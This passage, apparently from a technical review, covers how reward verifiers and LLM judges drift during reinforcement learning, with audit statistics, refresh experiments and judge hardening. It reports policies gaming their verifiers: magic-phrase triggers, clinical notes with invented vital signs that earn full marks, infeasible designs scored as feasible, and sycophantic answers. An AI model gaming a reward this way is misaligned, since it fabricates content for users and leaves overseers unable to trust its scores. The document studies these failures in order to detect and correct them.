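Wan and colleagues also divide the increase in the panel's score from the first checkpoint to the last by the increase in the training verifier's score. This ratio estimates how much of the improvement is real. In the magic-phrase example, true accuracy rose by 0.10 and the verifier reward by 0.39, so the ratio would be about 0.26 with a perfect panel. They advise reporting both increases beside the ratio, which becomes unstable when the verifier's score has hardly changed.

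Some verifiers come with a calibrated margin, chosen to contain the true outcome for, say, 90% of a held-out set. That coverage is guaranteed for later outputs only if they come from the same distribution as the held-out set. Training on the verifier's scores changes the distribution, and Wan and colleagues point out that a single recalibration stops holding after the next round of training.

### How many labels an audit needs

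Let $p_0$ be the false positive rate on the base policy's outputs, $p_1$ the rate at a later checkpoint and $\bar p$ their average. To detect the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% significance level and with 80% power, the developer needs about

$$n=\frac{\Big(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)}\Big)^2}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

wrong outputs from each policy. Power is the probability that the test detects a difference of that size if it exists. For a rise from 3% to 8%, $n$ is about 325. Only wrong outputs count towards this number, and the developer doesn't know which outputs are wrong before labelling them. If one output in five is wrong and the developer labels outputs at random, the audit takes about 1,600 labels per checkpoint.

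| Rise in false positive rate | Wrong outputs needed | Labels if 1 output in 5 is wrong | Labels if 1 output in 20 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% to 5% | about 1,500 | 7,500 | 30,000 |
| 3% to 8% | about 325 | 1,600 | 6,500 |
| 3% to 30% | about 30 | 150 | 600 |

Large drift therefore takes little work to find, but small drift can take too much work to look for. Audits also take more work as the policy improves, because the policy makes fewer mistakes on which to test the verifier.

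In the 1,600-label example, separating outputs by verdict reduces the labels needed by about a fifth if the verifier rejects 2% of correct answers. If half of all outputs were wrong, it would reduce them by about half. But this requires using nearly all the labels on accepted outputs, which leaves too few on rejected ones to measure the false negative rate well.

Suppose the audit finds that the verifier accepts 10 of 325 wrong outputs from the base policy and 26 of 325 from the later checkpoint. The 95% intervals for the two acceptance rates, 1.7–5.6% and 5.5–11.5%, overlap slightly, but a direct test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.006. A developer who waited for the intervals to separate would miss some real changes.

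These calculations assume that the labels are independent, which they aren't if several outputs answer the same prompt. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight outputs to one prompt. Those eight outputs carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones, by the formula Kohli used for judges with correlated errors. At that rate, 1,600 labels from 200 prompts would be equivalent to about 340 independent labels. Taking one output from each of 1,600 prompts avoids this loss.

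### Checking many checkpoints

When nothing has changed, a test at the 5% level gives a false alarm in one audit out of 20 on average. If a developer audits 20 checkpoints and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The actual chance is somewhat lower because every comparison reuses the same base-policy sample, but it is far above 5%.

The simplest correction divides the significance level by the number of audits. With 20 audits, each test uses a level of 0.25%, and detecting a rise from 3% to 8% requires about 620 wrong outputs per checkpoint, which means labeling about 3,100 randomly chosen outputs. Wan and colleagues mention another option, a class of tests that remain valid even if the auditor adds labels a few at a time and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

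A developer can use signals that are easy to collect, such as a small labelled sample or the self-internalization gap, to decide when to run a full audit. The audit should use new outputs, because the outputs that triggered it are likely to overstate the problem. If a developer chooses the checkpoint with the lowest measured error rate, that rate probably understates the true one, because some of the checkpoint's apparent advantage is luck. The developer should measure it again on new prompts.

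### How training can make a perfect checker look worthless

More labels don't help if they record something other than what the verifier checks. Many training rewards combine several verifiers, each checking one condition, such as correct formatting or staying within a memory limit. A developer who has labels only for overall success may use them to judge one of these verifiers. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) prove in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* that the verifier can then appear to fail simply because the policy has improved. They call this on-policy audit collapse.

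In their analysis, an output succeeds if it meets two conditions, $F$ and $M$, and the verifier scores only $F$. The audit uses AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the verifier gives a random success a higher score than a random failure, with ties counting as half. AUC is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for random guessing.

Some failures violate $F$, so a good $F$-verifier should give them low scores. The other failures satisfy $F$ and violate only $M$. Let $q$ be the share of failures that satisfy $F$. Write $A_{\text{own}}$ for the AUC between successes and failures that violate $F$, which are the verifier's own failures to catch. Write $A_{\text{cross}}$ for the AUC between successes and failures that satisfy $F$. A randomly drawn failure satisfies $F$ with probability $q$, so

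$$A=(1-q)\,A_{\text{own}}+q\,A_{\text{cross}}.$$

A perfect $F$-checker has $A_{\text{own}}=1$. It gives successes and $F$-satisfying failures the same score, so its $A_{\text{cross}}$ is 0.5 and its overall AUC is $1-q/2$. As the policy learns to satisfy $F$, nearly all remaining failures come from $M$, so the checker's AUC falls towards 0.5 although its scores haven't changed.

Cieślak and Łubiński observed this on GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems. $F$ meant putting the final answer in a box, as the instructions required, and $M$ meant getting that answer right. They trained a Qwen2.5 policy with DPO and compared a learned format verifier with an exact program that looked for the box.

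| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in a box | 42% | 98% |
| Answers both boxed and correct | 30% | 65% |
| Share of failures already in a box, $q$ | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| Learned verifier's AUC against overall success | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Learned verifier's AUC on its own failures | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| Perfect checker's AUC against overall success | 0.92 | 0.52 |

The learned verifier was almost as good as before at spotting missing boxes, but the policy rarely left them out any more. Error rates have the same problem. If a failed output counts as a false positive whenever the $F$-verifier accepts it, a perfect $F$-verifier has a false positive rate of $q$, which rises from 16% to 96% here. Mahmoud and colleagues avoided this mistake in their rubric study by having the panel grade each criterion separately.

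The AUC against overall success may contain no information at all about $A_{\text{own}}$. Since $A_{\text{cross}}$ must lie between 0 and 1, someone who knows only $A$ and $q$ can conclude that

$$\max\!\Big(0,\frac{A-q}{1-q}\Big)\;\le\; A_{\text{own}}\;\le\;\min\!\Big(1,\frac{A}{1-q}\Big).$$

This range runs from 0 to 1 when $q$ is at least as large as both $A$ and $1-A$. With $A=0.52$ and $q=0.96$, the verifier could have $A_{\text{own}}=1$ and $A_{\text{cross}}=0.50$, or $A_{\text{own}}=0$ and $A_{\text{cross}}=0.54$. In the second case, it scores every $F$-violation above every success. More data on overall success would not separate these possibilities, because the limitation isn't sampling error.

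A low AUC doesn't show that the verifier is fine either, because real exploitation also lowers the AUC. For example, Cieślak and Łubiński trained a generator of rocket-engine designs directly against a feasibility verifier. The verifier gave its designs a feasibility score of 0.9999, but only 1.8% were feasible.

An auditor with labels for $F$ at two checkpoints can separate the two causes. The effect of the changed mix of failures is the change in $q$ times the difference between the cross AUC and the own-failure AUC at the earlier checkpoint. The rest of the change in AUC comes from changes in how well the verifier ranks each kind of failure. On GSM8K, $q$ rose by 0.80 and the difference was −0.49, so the changed mix accounts for about 0.39 of the 0.41 fall in AUC.

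The collapse can happen quickly. In another experiment, policies designed small 3D-printed rocket engines that had to be feasible and hit a target mass. The researchers sampled from each policy every 250 steps. In the first 250 steps of one DPO run, $q$ rose from 0.34 to 0.95 and the feasibility verifier's AUC fell to 0.54, but its AUC on its own failures was at least 0.85 at every checkpoint. In a run whose training data rewarded only the right mass, $q$ stayed between 0.28 and 0.41, and the AUC changed little. This contrast is good evidence that the mix of failures caused the collapse, though each run used only one seed.

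### When the audit prefers a worse verifier

Some developers might accept an uninformative AUC for one verifier and still use it to choose between two. That can go wrong too. Suppose verifier $f$ is better at catching violations of $F$, while verifier $g$ happens to respond to $M$ as well. Let $\Delta_{\text{own}}$ be $f$'s lead in own-failure AUC and $\Delta_{\text{cross}}$ be $g$'s lead in cross AUC. The audit prefers $g$ whenever

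$$q>q^*=\frac{\Delta_{\text{own}}}{\Delta_{\text{own}}+\Delta_{\text{cross}}}.$$

Cieślak and Łubiński call this audit inversion. In the engine task, a learned feasibility verifier had an own-failure AUC of 0.966 and a cross AUC of 0.519, compared with 1 and 0.5 for an exact program. The exact program leads by 0.034 on the first and the learned verifier by 0.019 on the second, so the learned verifier scores higher when $q$ exceeds $q^*=0.64$. At the trained policies' $q$ of 0.97, the learned verifier scored 0.532 and the exact program 0.515. On GSM8K, the learned verifier's cross AUC was below 0.5, so the perfect checker stayed ahead, as the formula predicts.

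The verifier with the highest possible score in this audit is one that predicts overall success. It beats a perfect $F$-checker by $q$ times the amount by which its cross AUC exceeds ½. Repeatedly choosing verifiers by this score would therefore replace a specialized checker with a general predictor of success, which may be worse at detecting the violations the specialized checker was meant to catch.

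In a more natural example using human-labelled Reddit comments, $F$ meant that a comment expressed no annoyance and $M$ that it expressed no gratitude. A simple word-count classifier for annoyance had an AUC of 0.679 on annoyance but only 0.442 in the audit. Adding a gratitude score lowered its AUC on annoyance to 0.570 and raised its audit AUC to 0.681. The threshold was 0.126, well below the actual $q$ of 0.522. The researchers chose gratitude after scanning the available emotions for a suitable case, so the example shows that inversion can occur in ordinary text but doesn't show how often. With disapproval in place of gratitude, the two classifiers' audit scores were too close to tell apart.

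### Refreshing a verifier because of a bad audit

A misleading measurement does more damage if a developer acts on it, and developers usually respond to a failing verifier by retraining it on the current policy's outputs. Cieślak and Łubiński tested this response on a task in which language models wrote settings for a program that detects heartbeats in electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. $F$ meant that the program was valid and stayed within limits on delay, processor time and memory, and $M$ meant that it located the heartbeats accurately.

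The researchers had already trained the two policies, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4-mini, with DPO. Each policy had two $F$-verifiers, a small neural network and a set of decision trees, both trained on the base policy's outputs. All four verifiers initially separated base-policy outputs that satisfied $F$ from those that violated it with an AUC of 1.000. The trained policies had almost stopped violating $F$. The share of auditable requests with no failure that violated $F$ rose from 13% to 100% for Llama and from 36% to between 64% and 72% for Phi.

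The researchers then continued training each verifier on the trained policies' outputs in three ways. The first used labels for overall success, and the second used labels for $F$. The third also used labels for $F$ but added an equal number of randomly chosen base-policy outputs, some of which violated $F$. To measure the practical effect, the researchers used each verifier to filter 16 candidate programs per request, then used a separate fixed score to choose among those that passed.

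The table gives the range over the four verifiers. "Unseen model" refers to Gemma-3-4B, whose outputs played no part in training the verifiers.

| Verifier | AUC for $F$, base policy's outputs | AUC for $F$, unseen model's outputs | Chosen programs that violate $F$ | Chosen programs that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the refresh | 1.000 | 0.998–1.000 | 14.4–15.2% | 49.5–56.5% |
| Labels for overall success | 0.519–0.908 | 0.493–0.708 | 16.3–20.6% | 44.7–53.5% |
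| Labels for $F$ | 0.765–1.000 | 0.775–0.999 | 14.4–17.7% | 47.8–56.5% |
| Labels for $F$, with base-policy outputs | 1.000 | 0.998–1.000 | 14.4–15.2% | 49.5–56.5% |

Labels for overall success damaged all four verifiers, two of them so badly that they did little better than guessing. The effect on the chosen programs was smaller, with their violation rate rising by 1.1 to 5.5 percentage points. A violation rate of up to about 15% was unavoidable because for some requests all 16 candidates violated $F$.

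Refreshing with correct labels for $F$ seriously damaged only one of the four verifiers, the decision trees for Llama. The other three lost at most 0.006 in AUC. So correct labels solved most of the problem here, though a developer couldn't have known in advance which verifier would fail. Adding base-policy outputs prevented the damage in every case.

Cieślak and Łubiński had recorded six predictions before the experiment, and five held. The failed prediction, which drew on a pilot study, was that a refresh with overall-success labels would raise the audit AUC of both Phi verifiers by at least 0.05. The AUC rose by 0.042 for the neural network and fell by 0.012 for the decision trees. Across all four verifiers, it rose twice and fell twice. A developer who refreshes a good verifier because of its audit AUC could therefore damage the verifier without improving the AUC.

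They also calculated the effect of a rule that automatically triggered this refresh whenever the audit AUC fell by 0.05. The rule would have replaced all four verifiers, although none was faulty. The average AUC for $F$ would have dropped from 1.000 to 0.719, and violations would have risen from 14.8% to 17.9%. An audit with labels for $F$ on base-policy outputs would have triggered no refresh. The researchers did this calculation after seeing the results, so it illustrates the danger but adds no independent evidence.

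### Auditing a component on its own failures

The fix is to test an $F$-verifier on outputs that violate $F$, and to keep such outputs in the data for any refresh. They get harder to find among the current policy's outputs as training succeeds. A random sample of $m$ failures contains about $m(1-q)$ that violate $F$, so collecting 100 requires labelling about 120 failures at $q=0.16$ and about 2,500 at $q=0.96$. The failures also have to be found before they can be labelled. When 65% of outputs succeed, finding 2,500 failures means checking about 7,100 outputs.

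Cieślak and Łubiński prove that no method that labels randomly drawn failures can avoid this growth in the number of labels needed. In their ECG data, the typical error in the estimated own-failure AUC was about 0.2 divided by the square root of the number of own failures, so 100 own failures give an error of about 0.02. At $q=1$ there are no own failures to find, so no number of labels from the current policy will help.

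Stored failures avoid this cost. The researchers suggest mixing them with current failures in two known proportions, $q_1$ and $q_2$, measuring the AUC against overall success for each mixture, and solving for

$$A_{\text{own}}=\frac{q_2A_1-q_1A_2}{q_2-q_1}.$$

For example, proportions of 0.2 and 0.8 and AUCs of 0.87 and 0.63 give an own-failure AUC of 0.95. If you already know which stored outputs violate $F$, it is simpler to calculate this AUC from them directly. Two ordinary checkpoints can't be used as the two mixtures, because the verifier may rank their outputs differently even within the same kind of failure.

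To refresh a verifier, the developer needs enough examples of the right kind, and random old data may not supply them. In the Reddit experiment, a classifier trained with correct labels but only eight annoyed comments had an AUC of 0.545. Adding 80 random comments raised it only to 0.550, since just four or five of them expressed annoyance. Adding 80 annoyed comments raised it to 0.606, and using all 303 gave 0.679. In the ECG task, random base-policy outputs were enough because the base policies still violated $F$ on most requests.

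A stored set contains only mistakes that somebody has already found, so it would not have revealed, for example, that Huang and colleagues' policy had begun to answer with "{". The fresh sample helps find new mistakes, while the stored set helps confirm that the verifier still catches old ones.

The evidence that refreshing a verifier can do harm comes from small verifiers. Cieślak and Łubiński did not refresh a verifier the size of a language model or run online reinforcement learning with a refreshed verifier. They also don't claim that any developer audits against overall success and then refreshes the verifier when the score falls. In the ECG task, a program could check the resource limit $F$ exactly, so a developer would hardly need a learned verifier there. The AUC formulas hold for verifiers of any size, but they describe only audits against overall success. If the developer has trusted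 labels for $F$ and tests the verifier on enough outputs that violate it, neither collapse nor inversion occurs.

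## Experiments on re-validating and refreshing the verifier

Once an audit shows that a verifier has drifted, a developer can correct it and train again. A correction can remove only errors that new information reveals. That information may come from labels on a few selected outputs, from a person who watches the policy work, or from an exact checker that takes over for some training steps. Researchers have tested all three, mostly in small experiments.

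### Eight labelled clinical notes

Dandapanthula and colleagues tested envelope sampling on clinical notes. Their method labels outputs that training could make common. The policy, Qwen3-4B, wrote each note from the transcript of a medical appointment. An 8-billion-parameter judge gave the note up to two points for each of nine elements, including symptoms, vital signs and the treatment plan. The reference grader, GPT-5.6 Terra, rated the note's quality from 0 to 1 and counted invented measurements.

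The judge's rubric awarded points for documenting vital signs, but the judge did not check whether they were real. In one appointment, the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal, yet the note listed exact values for blood pressure, heart rate and three other measurements. The judge gave the note 18 points out of 18, while the reference grader gave it 0.5 for quality. The base policy invented three or more values in only 1.6% of its notes.

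The experiment compared two ways of choosing notes to label.

1. The researchers drew eight notes, either from the base policy or by envelope sampling.
2. The reference grader scored them.
3. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote the judge's rubric. Its instructions allowed only changes that repaired a disagreement visible in the eight notes.
4. The base policy trained with DPO against the judge with its new rubric, for up to 128 updates.

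They repeated all four steps with three random seeds. Severe fabrication in the table means three or more invented values in one note.

| Updates | Quality, base-policy labels | Quality, envelope labels | Severe fabrication, base-policy labels | Severe fabrication, envelope labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.651 | 0.651 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 32 | 0.663 | 0.659 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 64 | 0.589 | 0.666 | 15.1% | 2.1% |
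| 128 | 0.563 | 0.658 | 19.8% | 1.0% |

After 32 updates, the two corrected judges looked equally good. After 128, the policy trained with base-policy labels was worse than the untrained one, and its quality was 0.095 lower than that of the policy trained with envelope labels (95% interval 0.049 to 0.150). Testing a refreshed judge with only a short training run would have missed this problem.

Envelope labels helped mostly by preventing harm. Quality rose by only 0.007 over the untrained policy, well within the margin of error.

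The two rubrics from the first seed suggest how the labels made a difference. Both included a warning against inventing vital signs. The rubric based on base-policy notes normally limited a category with a false claim to one point out of two, so a note with invented values could still earn some credit. The rubric based on envelope samples gave zero for any invented set of numbers. A refresh therefore has to identify an error and also penalize it enough that making it doesn't increase the reward.

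After 64 updates with that seed, 15 of 64 notes contained severe fabrication when the judge was uncorrected, 13 when it was corrected with base-policy labels, and none when it was corrected with envelope labels. When the researchers repeated the training with the same two rubrics and two other optimiser seeds, severe fabrication appeared in 15 of 128 notes with base-policy labels and 10 of 128 with envelope labels. Envelope labels still did better, but by a much smaller margin, so the earlier zero was partly due to chance.

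No physician graded the notes. The reference grader and the model that rewrote the rubric also both belong to the GPT-5.6 family, so they may apply similar standards for what makes a good note.

### Labelling the latest policy's outputs

To draw envelope samples, the researchers first need a policy trained against the uncorrected judge. They sample outputs from that policy and randomly discard some, with a higher chance of keeping those to which the policy assigns low probability. A developer could skip the discarding and label the policy's outputs directly, as developers usually do when they retrain a reward model between rounds of reinforcement learning.

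On clinical notes, the simpler method did at least as well. The table gives results after 64 updates, pooled over the three seeds.

| Source of the eight labelled notes | Quality | Notes with severe fabrication, of 192 |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.589 | 29 |
| Policy trained on the uncorrected judge | 0.680 | 1 |
| Envelope, aiming to keep 80% of that policy's notes | 0.666 | 4 |
| Envelope, aiming to keep 50% | 0.630 | 11 |

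Stronger reweighting was associated with worse results, although three seeds are too few to establish a trend. At the 80% setting, envelope sampling and direct sampling had 17 of their 24 chosen notes in common, so most of the benefit came from examining a policy that had already trained on the judge.

The second task used trivia questions for which the user suggested a wrong answer. The policy, Qwen3.8-27B, could choose only the correct answer or the user's, and the judge was instructed to reward agreement with the user. The policy initially chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. Because only two outputs were possible, the researchers could calculate the effect of training exactly from the tilt formula. At a pressure of $\beta=4$, the uncorrected judge raised the error rate to 37.7%.

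Each label replaced the judge's score for one answer with the true reward, and the 58 questions had 116 answers to label in total. After 256 draws, the error rate was 33.5% with base-policy sampling, 4.8% with direct sampling from the judge-trained policy and 2.1% with envelope sampling. Reaching all 116 answers took about 450 draws with envelope sampling, 1,055 with direct sampling from the judge-trained policy and more than 14,000 with base-policy sampling.

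These figures show how much effort base-policy sampling can waste, but they are weak evidence for the envelope. The envelope picked the wrong answer half the time, so choosing between the two answers at random would have worked about as well. A developer with only two possible answers per question could also label both.

A partial correction can slightly increase errors. The researchers applied the same corrected scores to questions on which the user denied the correct answer. The error rate on these questions was 3.4% with the uncorrected judge, 4.6% after correction with base-policy labels and 2.4% after correction with envelope labels. Base-policy labels mostly replaced the scores of correct answers, which can leave a correct answer with a lower score than an unlabelled wrong one.

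The envelope has a clearer advantage when a judge makes several errors of different sizes. In a simulation, the judge overrated four bad outputs by 8, 5, 3 and 1.5 points. Training concentrated the policy on the most overrated output, so its samples contained little information about the other three. Labelling those samples left the loss from training above 3.4, while 64 envelope labels reduced it to below 0.2. Repeated rounds of training and labelling might find the remaining errors one at a time, but each round adds a training run.

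### Rewriting a rubric without labels

Trusted labels are expensive, so a developer may want to refresh a judge without them. One option is to have a model clarify ambiguous wording in the rubric, in the hope that several judges will then agree more often. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested this on three sets of human-rated outputs. The researchers preregistered nine comparisons and included a control that added random clauses to the rubric.

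On SummEval, a collection of news summaries, the judges agreed with one another more after the full procedure than with either the original rubric or the random clauses. Their agreement with expert ratings changed by −0.007, with an interval from −0.037 to 0.021. On HealthBench, the procedure changed neither the judges' agreement with one another nor, after correction for multiple comparisons, their agreement with people. On USR, the third collection, agreement among the judges rose slightly, but the rise did not meet the threshold set in advance.

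Clearer wording can make judges repeat the same mistake more consistently. A developer who accepted new rubrics based on agreement among judges would have accepted the SummEval revision, although it brought the judges no closer to human opinion. The study used fixed outputs, so it doesn't show what training against the clarified rubrics would do.

### Revising a judge when progress stalls

A developer also has to decide when to collect labels, and *VeriFine* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) based that decision on training results. The policy was an 8-billion-parameter driving model that took camera images as input, explained what the car should do and predicted its path. The verifier had two parts. A large teacher judge, Claude Opus 5, applied a written rubric to the explanation and the proposed action. A 2-billion-parameter student judge learned to imitate the teacher and supplied the GRPO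 reward. The student took 0.07 seconds per output, and the teacher took about 21 seconds.

A separate judge, which could see human-written explanations, served as a fixed reference grader. It regularly scored the policy on 2,134 driving situations. Let $\Delta P_t$ be the change in its score since the last check and $\Delta R_t$ the change in the training judge's score. The system tracks the average of the last $K$ values of $\Delta P_t$, which falls toward zero when the policy stops improving, and the discrepancy

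$$G_t=|\Delta R_t-\Delta P_t|.$$

Stalled progress or a large discrepancy can trigger a revision of the judge. Because $G_t$ compares only the latest changes, it can miss slow drift. Suppose that between consecutive checks the training judge's score rises by 1 point and the reference score by 0.5. Then $G_t$ stays at 0.5, but after 20 checks the gap between the two scores has grown by 10 points. Tracking the total reward gap as well would catch this.

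After a trigger, an AI agent selects outputs from the newest policy on which the judge seems uncertain, inconsistent or especially influential. Human experts score these outputs. The agent then proposes changes to the rubric and keeps a change only if it brings the teacher closer to the experts on the new cases without making it much worse on old ones. When rubric changes stop helping, the agent shows the experts the remaining disagreements, and they can correct the judge, clarify the rubric or revise their own scores. Experts who see the judge's explanation may adopt its view, but the researchers froze the labels in a separate test set before revising the rubric.

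Over three rounds, the teacher's correlation with human scores rose from 0.55 to 0.85. The gain was smaller, from 0.67 to 0.85, when Claude Opus 5 was the underlying model both before and after the revisions.

The first student judge had a correlation of 0.72 with human judgments on ordinary driving situations but only 0.07 on the difficult cases collected later. The second reached 0.74 on those cases. The first judge was almost useless on the later cases, but this reflects a change of prompts as well as drift. Those cases contained new hazards, such as pedestrians entering the car's lane, and the selection favoured outputs that were hard for the judge. Its error on a random sample of the policy's outputs was probably smaller.

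To measure the effect on training, the researchers started each round from the same base policy and trained it with the same budget, once on randomly chosen situations and once on situations chosen with the judge's help. The table gives the reference grader's score out of 100 and the average distance between the predicted and recorded paths.

| Judge that supplied the reward | Score, random situations | Path error, random situations | Score, chosen situations | Path error, chosen situations |
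|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 60.6 | 2.14 m | 60.6 | 2.14 m |
| First round | 58.7 | 2.59 m | 67.3 | 2.18 m |
| Second round | 65.3 | 2.32 m | 70.6 | 2.14 m |
| Third round | 68.5 | 2.22 m | 71.6 | 2.12 m |

The random situations are the better test of the judge because the method of choosing data stays the same. On these, the first judge made the policy worse than before training, while the third raised its score by 8 points. Path error, which is measured without a judge, also fell from the first round to the third, but it never fell below the base policy's on random situations and barely did on chosen ones. The explanations therefore improved much more than the driving paths, whose error the reward did not measure directly.

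Zhou and colleagues also applied the procedure to robot navigation, where the judge selected examples for supervised fine-tuning and supplied no reward. The policy's score rose from 68.1 to 77.6. This result supports using a revised judge to select data but doesn't test the judge under reinforcement learning.

### Updating the verifier during training

If the Qwen Team is right that no fixed reward function stays effective as a policy improves, occasional revisions may come too late. In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025), Cui, Yuan and colleagues update a process reward model alongside the policy. Their method, PRIME, gives the token $y_t$ the reward

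$$r_t=\lambda\,\log\frac{m(y_t\mid h_t)}{m_0(y_t\mid h_t)},$$

where $m$ is a language model that serves as the reward model, $m_0$ is a fixed reference model and $h_t$ is the prompt together with the output so far. This has the same form as the implicit reward in DPO. An answer checker or test suite labels each finished output as correct or incorrect, and the training program adjusts $m$ so that the sum of the token rewards predicts that label. Nobody has to label individual steps.

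Cui and colleagues found that a frozen reward model became less accurate at separating correct from incorrect outputs as the policy changed, while one that they kept updating became more accurate. At every step, an external checker labeled the current policy's outputs, and the updated model trained on those labels. The reward model can still learn any systematic mistake that the checker makes.

A verifier updated without an outside source of labels can learn to accept the policy's errors. Suppose a classifier wrongly accepts an output and the next update uses that judgment as a positive label. The classifier becomes more confident, the policy produces more such outputs, and the following update has more wrong labels. Majority voting can fail in much the same way because it derives its labels from the policy's own answers.

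*EvoHIL* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) blocks this loop in a system that trains robot arms. A classifier looks at camera images and gives a reward when it classifies the robot's task as finished. A human operator can also confirm success. When the classifier retrains, the images the operator confirmed count as successes and all others count provisionally as failures, so the classifier's own verdicts never become positive labels.

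This rule protects against false positives but makes the labels incomplete. Let $Y=1$ if the robot truly succeeded and $C=1$ if the operator confirmed it, and write $q(o)$ for the probability that the operator confirms a success seen in image $o$. Then

$$P(C=1\mid o)=q(o)\,P(Y=1\mid o).$$

The confirmations rank images correctly if $q is the same for all of them, but may not if $q$ varies. Suppose the operator confirms 90% of successes in bright light and 50% in dim light. A bright image with a 60% chance of success then has a 54% chance of confirmation, while a dim image with a 90% chance of success has only a 45% chance. A classifier that learned these labels perfectly would rank the two images in the wrong order.

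### Testing a new verifier before using it

A faulty update is especially serious in robotics because restoring the old software doesn't repair a damaged object. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* that a robot can reinforce a scoring error and then carry out the faulty action on real hardware.

Zhang and colleagues therefore test each new classifier before using it. They hold out a quarter of the labelled images and compute balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on successes and failures, on which random guessing scores 50%. A new classifier must score above 92% to replace the old one. If the held-out images don't include both successes and failures, the system keeps the old classifier.

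A classifier that passes still takes over gradually. If $\theta$ stands for the new parameters and $\theta_{\text{dep}}$ for those in use, each accepted update sets

$$\theta_{\text{dep}}\leftarrow 0.9\,\theta_{\text{dep}}+0.1\,\theta.$$

After 10 accepted updates, the original parameters still have a weight of $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. This gradual blending avoids sudden changes in the reward but delays corrections. The gate tests the new classifier, but the robot uses the blend, so a stricter procedure would test the blend as well.

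The researchers changed the scene twice during training on each of two tasks. On the task of pushing a sweet, the updated classifier finished with about 96% agreement with the operator's confirmations, compared with 46% for the original classifier. On the task of putting away a medicine box, the updated classifier's agreement fell to about 65% after one scene change and recovered to 91%, while the original's fell to 40%. Each result comes from a single run. The measurements used images from the pool that supplied the training labels, so they probably overstate the updated classifier's agreement.

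Success rates are a more independent check. Under altered lighting, the system without classifier updates succeeded in 70% of attempts at the first task and 47% at the second. The complete system reached 93% and 73%.

The experiment shows that a frozen visual verifier can fail when its surroundings change and that human confirmations can repair it. It provides little evidence about verifier drift, because the researchers caused the failure by changing the scene. A policy that learned to fool the classifier might produce images that look like confirmed successes, and the operator would have to notice that the task was unfinished.

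The held-out data determines what a gate can catch. A test set drawn only from the current policy's outputs could miss the damage that Cieślak and Łubiński found when they refreshed verifiers on current outputs. *VeriFine* guards against this by requiring that a new rubric still work on old cases. Neither gate measures how reliable a new verifier remains when a policy trains against it.

### Training a judge on outputs that fooled it

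A developer can search for outputs that fool the judge and fine-tune the judge to reject them before a policy finds them. This is known as hardening the judge. The developer can search manually or train a second policy to find wrong outputs that earn high scores.

In one such experiment, hardening the judge against known errors reduced the mean number of false positives during training from 655 to 42, a drop of about 94%. When the researchers searched again, they found new triggers that still passed the hardened judge between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

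The number of false positives in a training run depends partly on which triggers the policy happens to discover. A further search deliberately targets the triggers that remain, so its success rate better indicates how the judge would perform against a more capable or more persistent policy. Developers should therefore keep the triggers used for fine-tuning separate from those used for testing. Even then, a test covers only the kinds of trigger that the search can find.

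Hardening a judge may also fix some errors and introduce others, as ordinary fine-tuning did with Huang and colleagues' answer verifier. A hardened judge should therefore be retested on ordinary outputs and on every trigger that the old version handled correctly.

### Using the true reward for some steps

If a perfect checker exists but is too slow or expensive to use all the time, it can replace the flawed verifier at regular intervals. Egashira and colleagues tried this with their arithmetic problems. When they used a perfect checker every 10 steps, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. To prevent a collapse, they had to use it every two steps.

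A simplified model explains the difference. Suppose a step with the perfect checker raises accuracy by $u$ and a step with the flawed verifier lowers it by $d$. With the perfect checker at every $k$th step, accuracy rises overall if

$$u>(k-1)\,d.$$

On a plateau, the flawed verifier accepts nearly everything, so it barely moves the policy and $d$ is close to zero. Even infrequent correct rewards then lead to progress. When the verifier rewards worse behaviour, $d$ may be almost as large as $u$. An interval of 10 works only if $d$ is less than a ninth of $u$, while an interval of 2 works whenever $d$ is smaller than $u$. The effects of real updates vary, so the formula explains the pattern but can't be used to choose an interval.

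Checking the verifier every two steps means grading half of all training outputs. With 256 outputs per step, as in these experiments, that takes 12,800 true labels per 100 steps, compared with 2,560 for a check every 10 steps. An exact arithmetic program can easily provide that many, but human experts could not. Where labels are scarce, using them to correct the verifier is likely to achieve more than using them to check it, because one correction affects every later step.

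### Re-validation after the judge changes

A provider may also replace the judge for reasons unrelated to the training run. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, propose a procedure for deciding which checks to repeat. Their main judge, a commercial model called Jev, returns the probability that a response is harmful. Verdicts in which Jev is at least 93% confident can be kept, and the rest can go to a stronger judge. The dangerous errors are harmful responses that Jev confidently passes as safe, because they never reach the stronger judge.

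The procedure has four stages.

1. Choose the judge's questions and a confidence threshold on 100 labelled examples. The threshold is the lowest at which confident verdicts are at least 95% accurate.
2. Test the judge on a larger fixed set of human-labelled responses.
3. Train a policy against the judge and measure whether it produces more harmful responses that the judge confidently passes.
4. Have people label 200 responses from late in training.

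After a version update, a developer repeats the second and third stages and checks whether the old threshold still meets the 95% rule. If the developer switches to a different judge, they repeat all four stages.

When Jev moved from version 1.13.0 to 1.14.0, rescoring all 4,324 test items cost 14 US cents. The two versions agreed on 98.2% to 99.3% of items, depending on the dataset. On one set of 267 harmful responses, the old version confidently passed 30 and the new version 29. The old threshold still gave 97.3% accuracy on confident verdicts. Choosing a new threshold by the same rule would have lowered that accuracy to 86% because of one or two examples, so Lee and colleagues recommend keeping a threshold that still works.

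A different judge may share the first one's weaknesses. Of the 30 harmful responses that Jev confidently passed, the open safety classifiers Llama-Guard-3 and WildGuard also missed 15 and 16, respectively. If Jev's and Llama-Guard-3's errors were independent, Llama-Guard-3 would have missed about three. Raising Jev's threshold to 99% would reduce confident misses from 11.2% to 1.9% of harmful responses, but would increase the share of all responses sent to the stronger judge from 19% to 63%.

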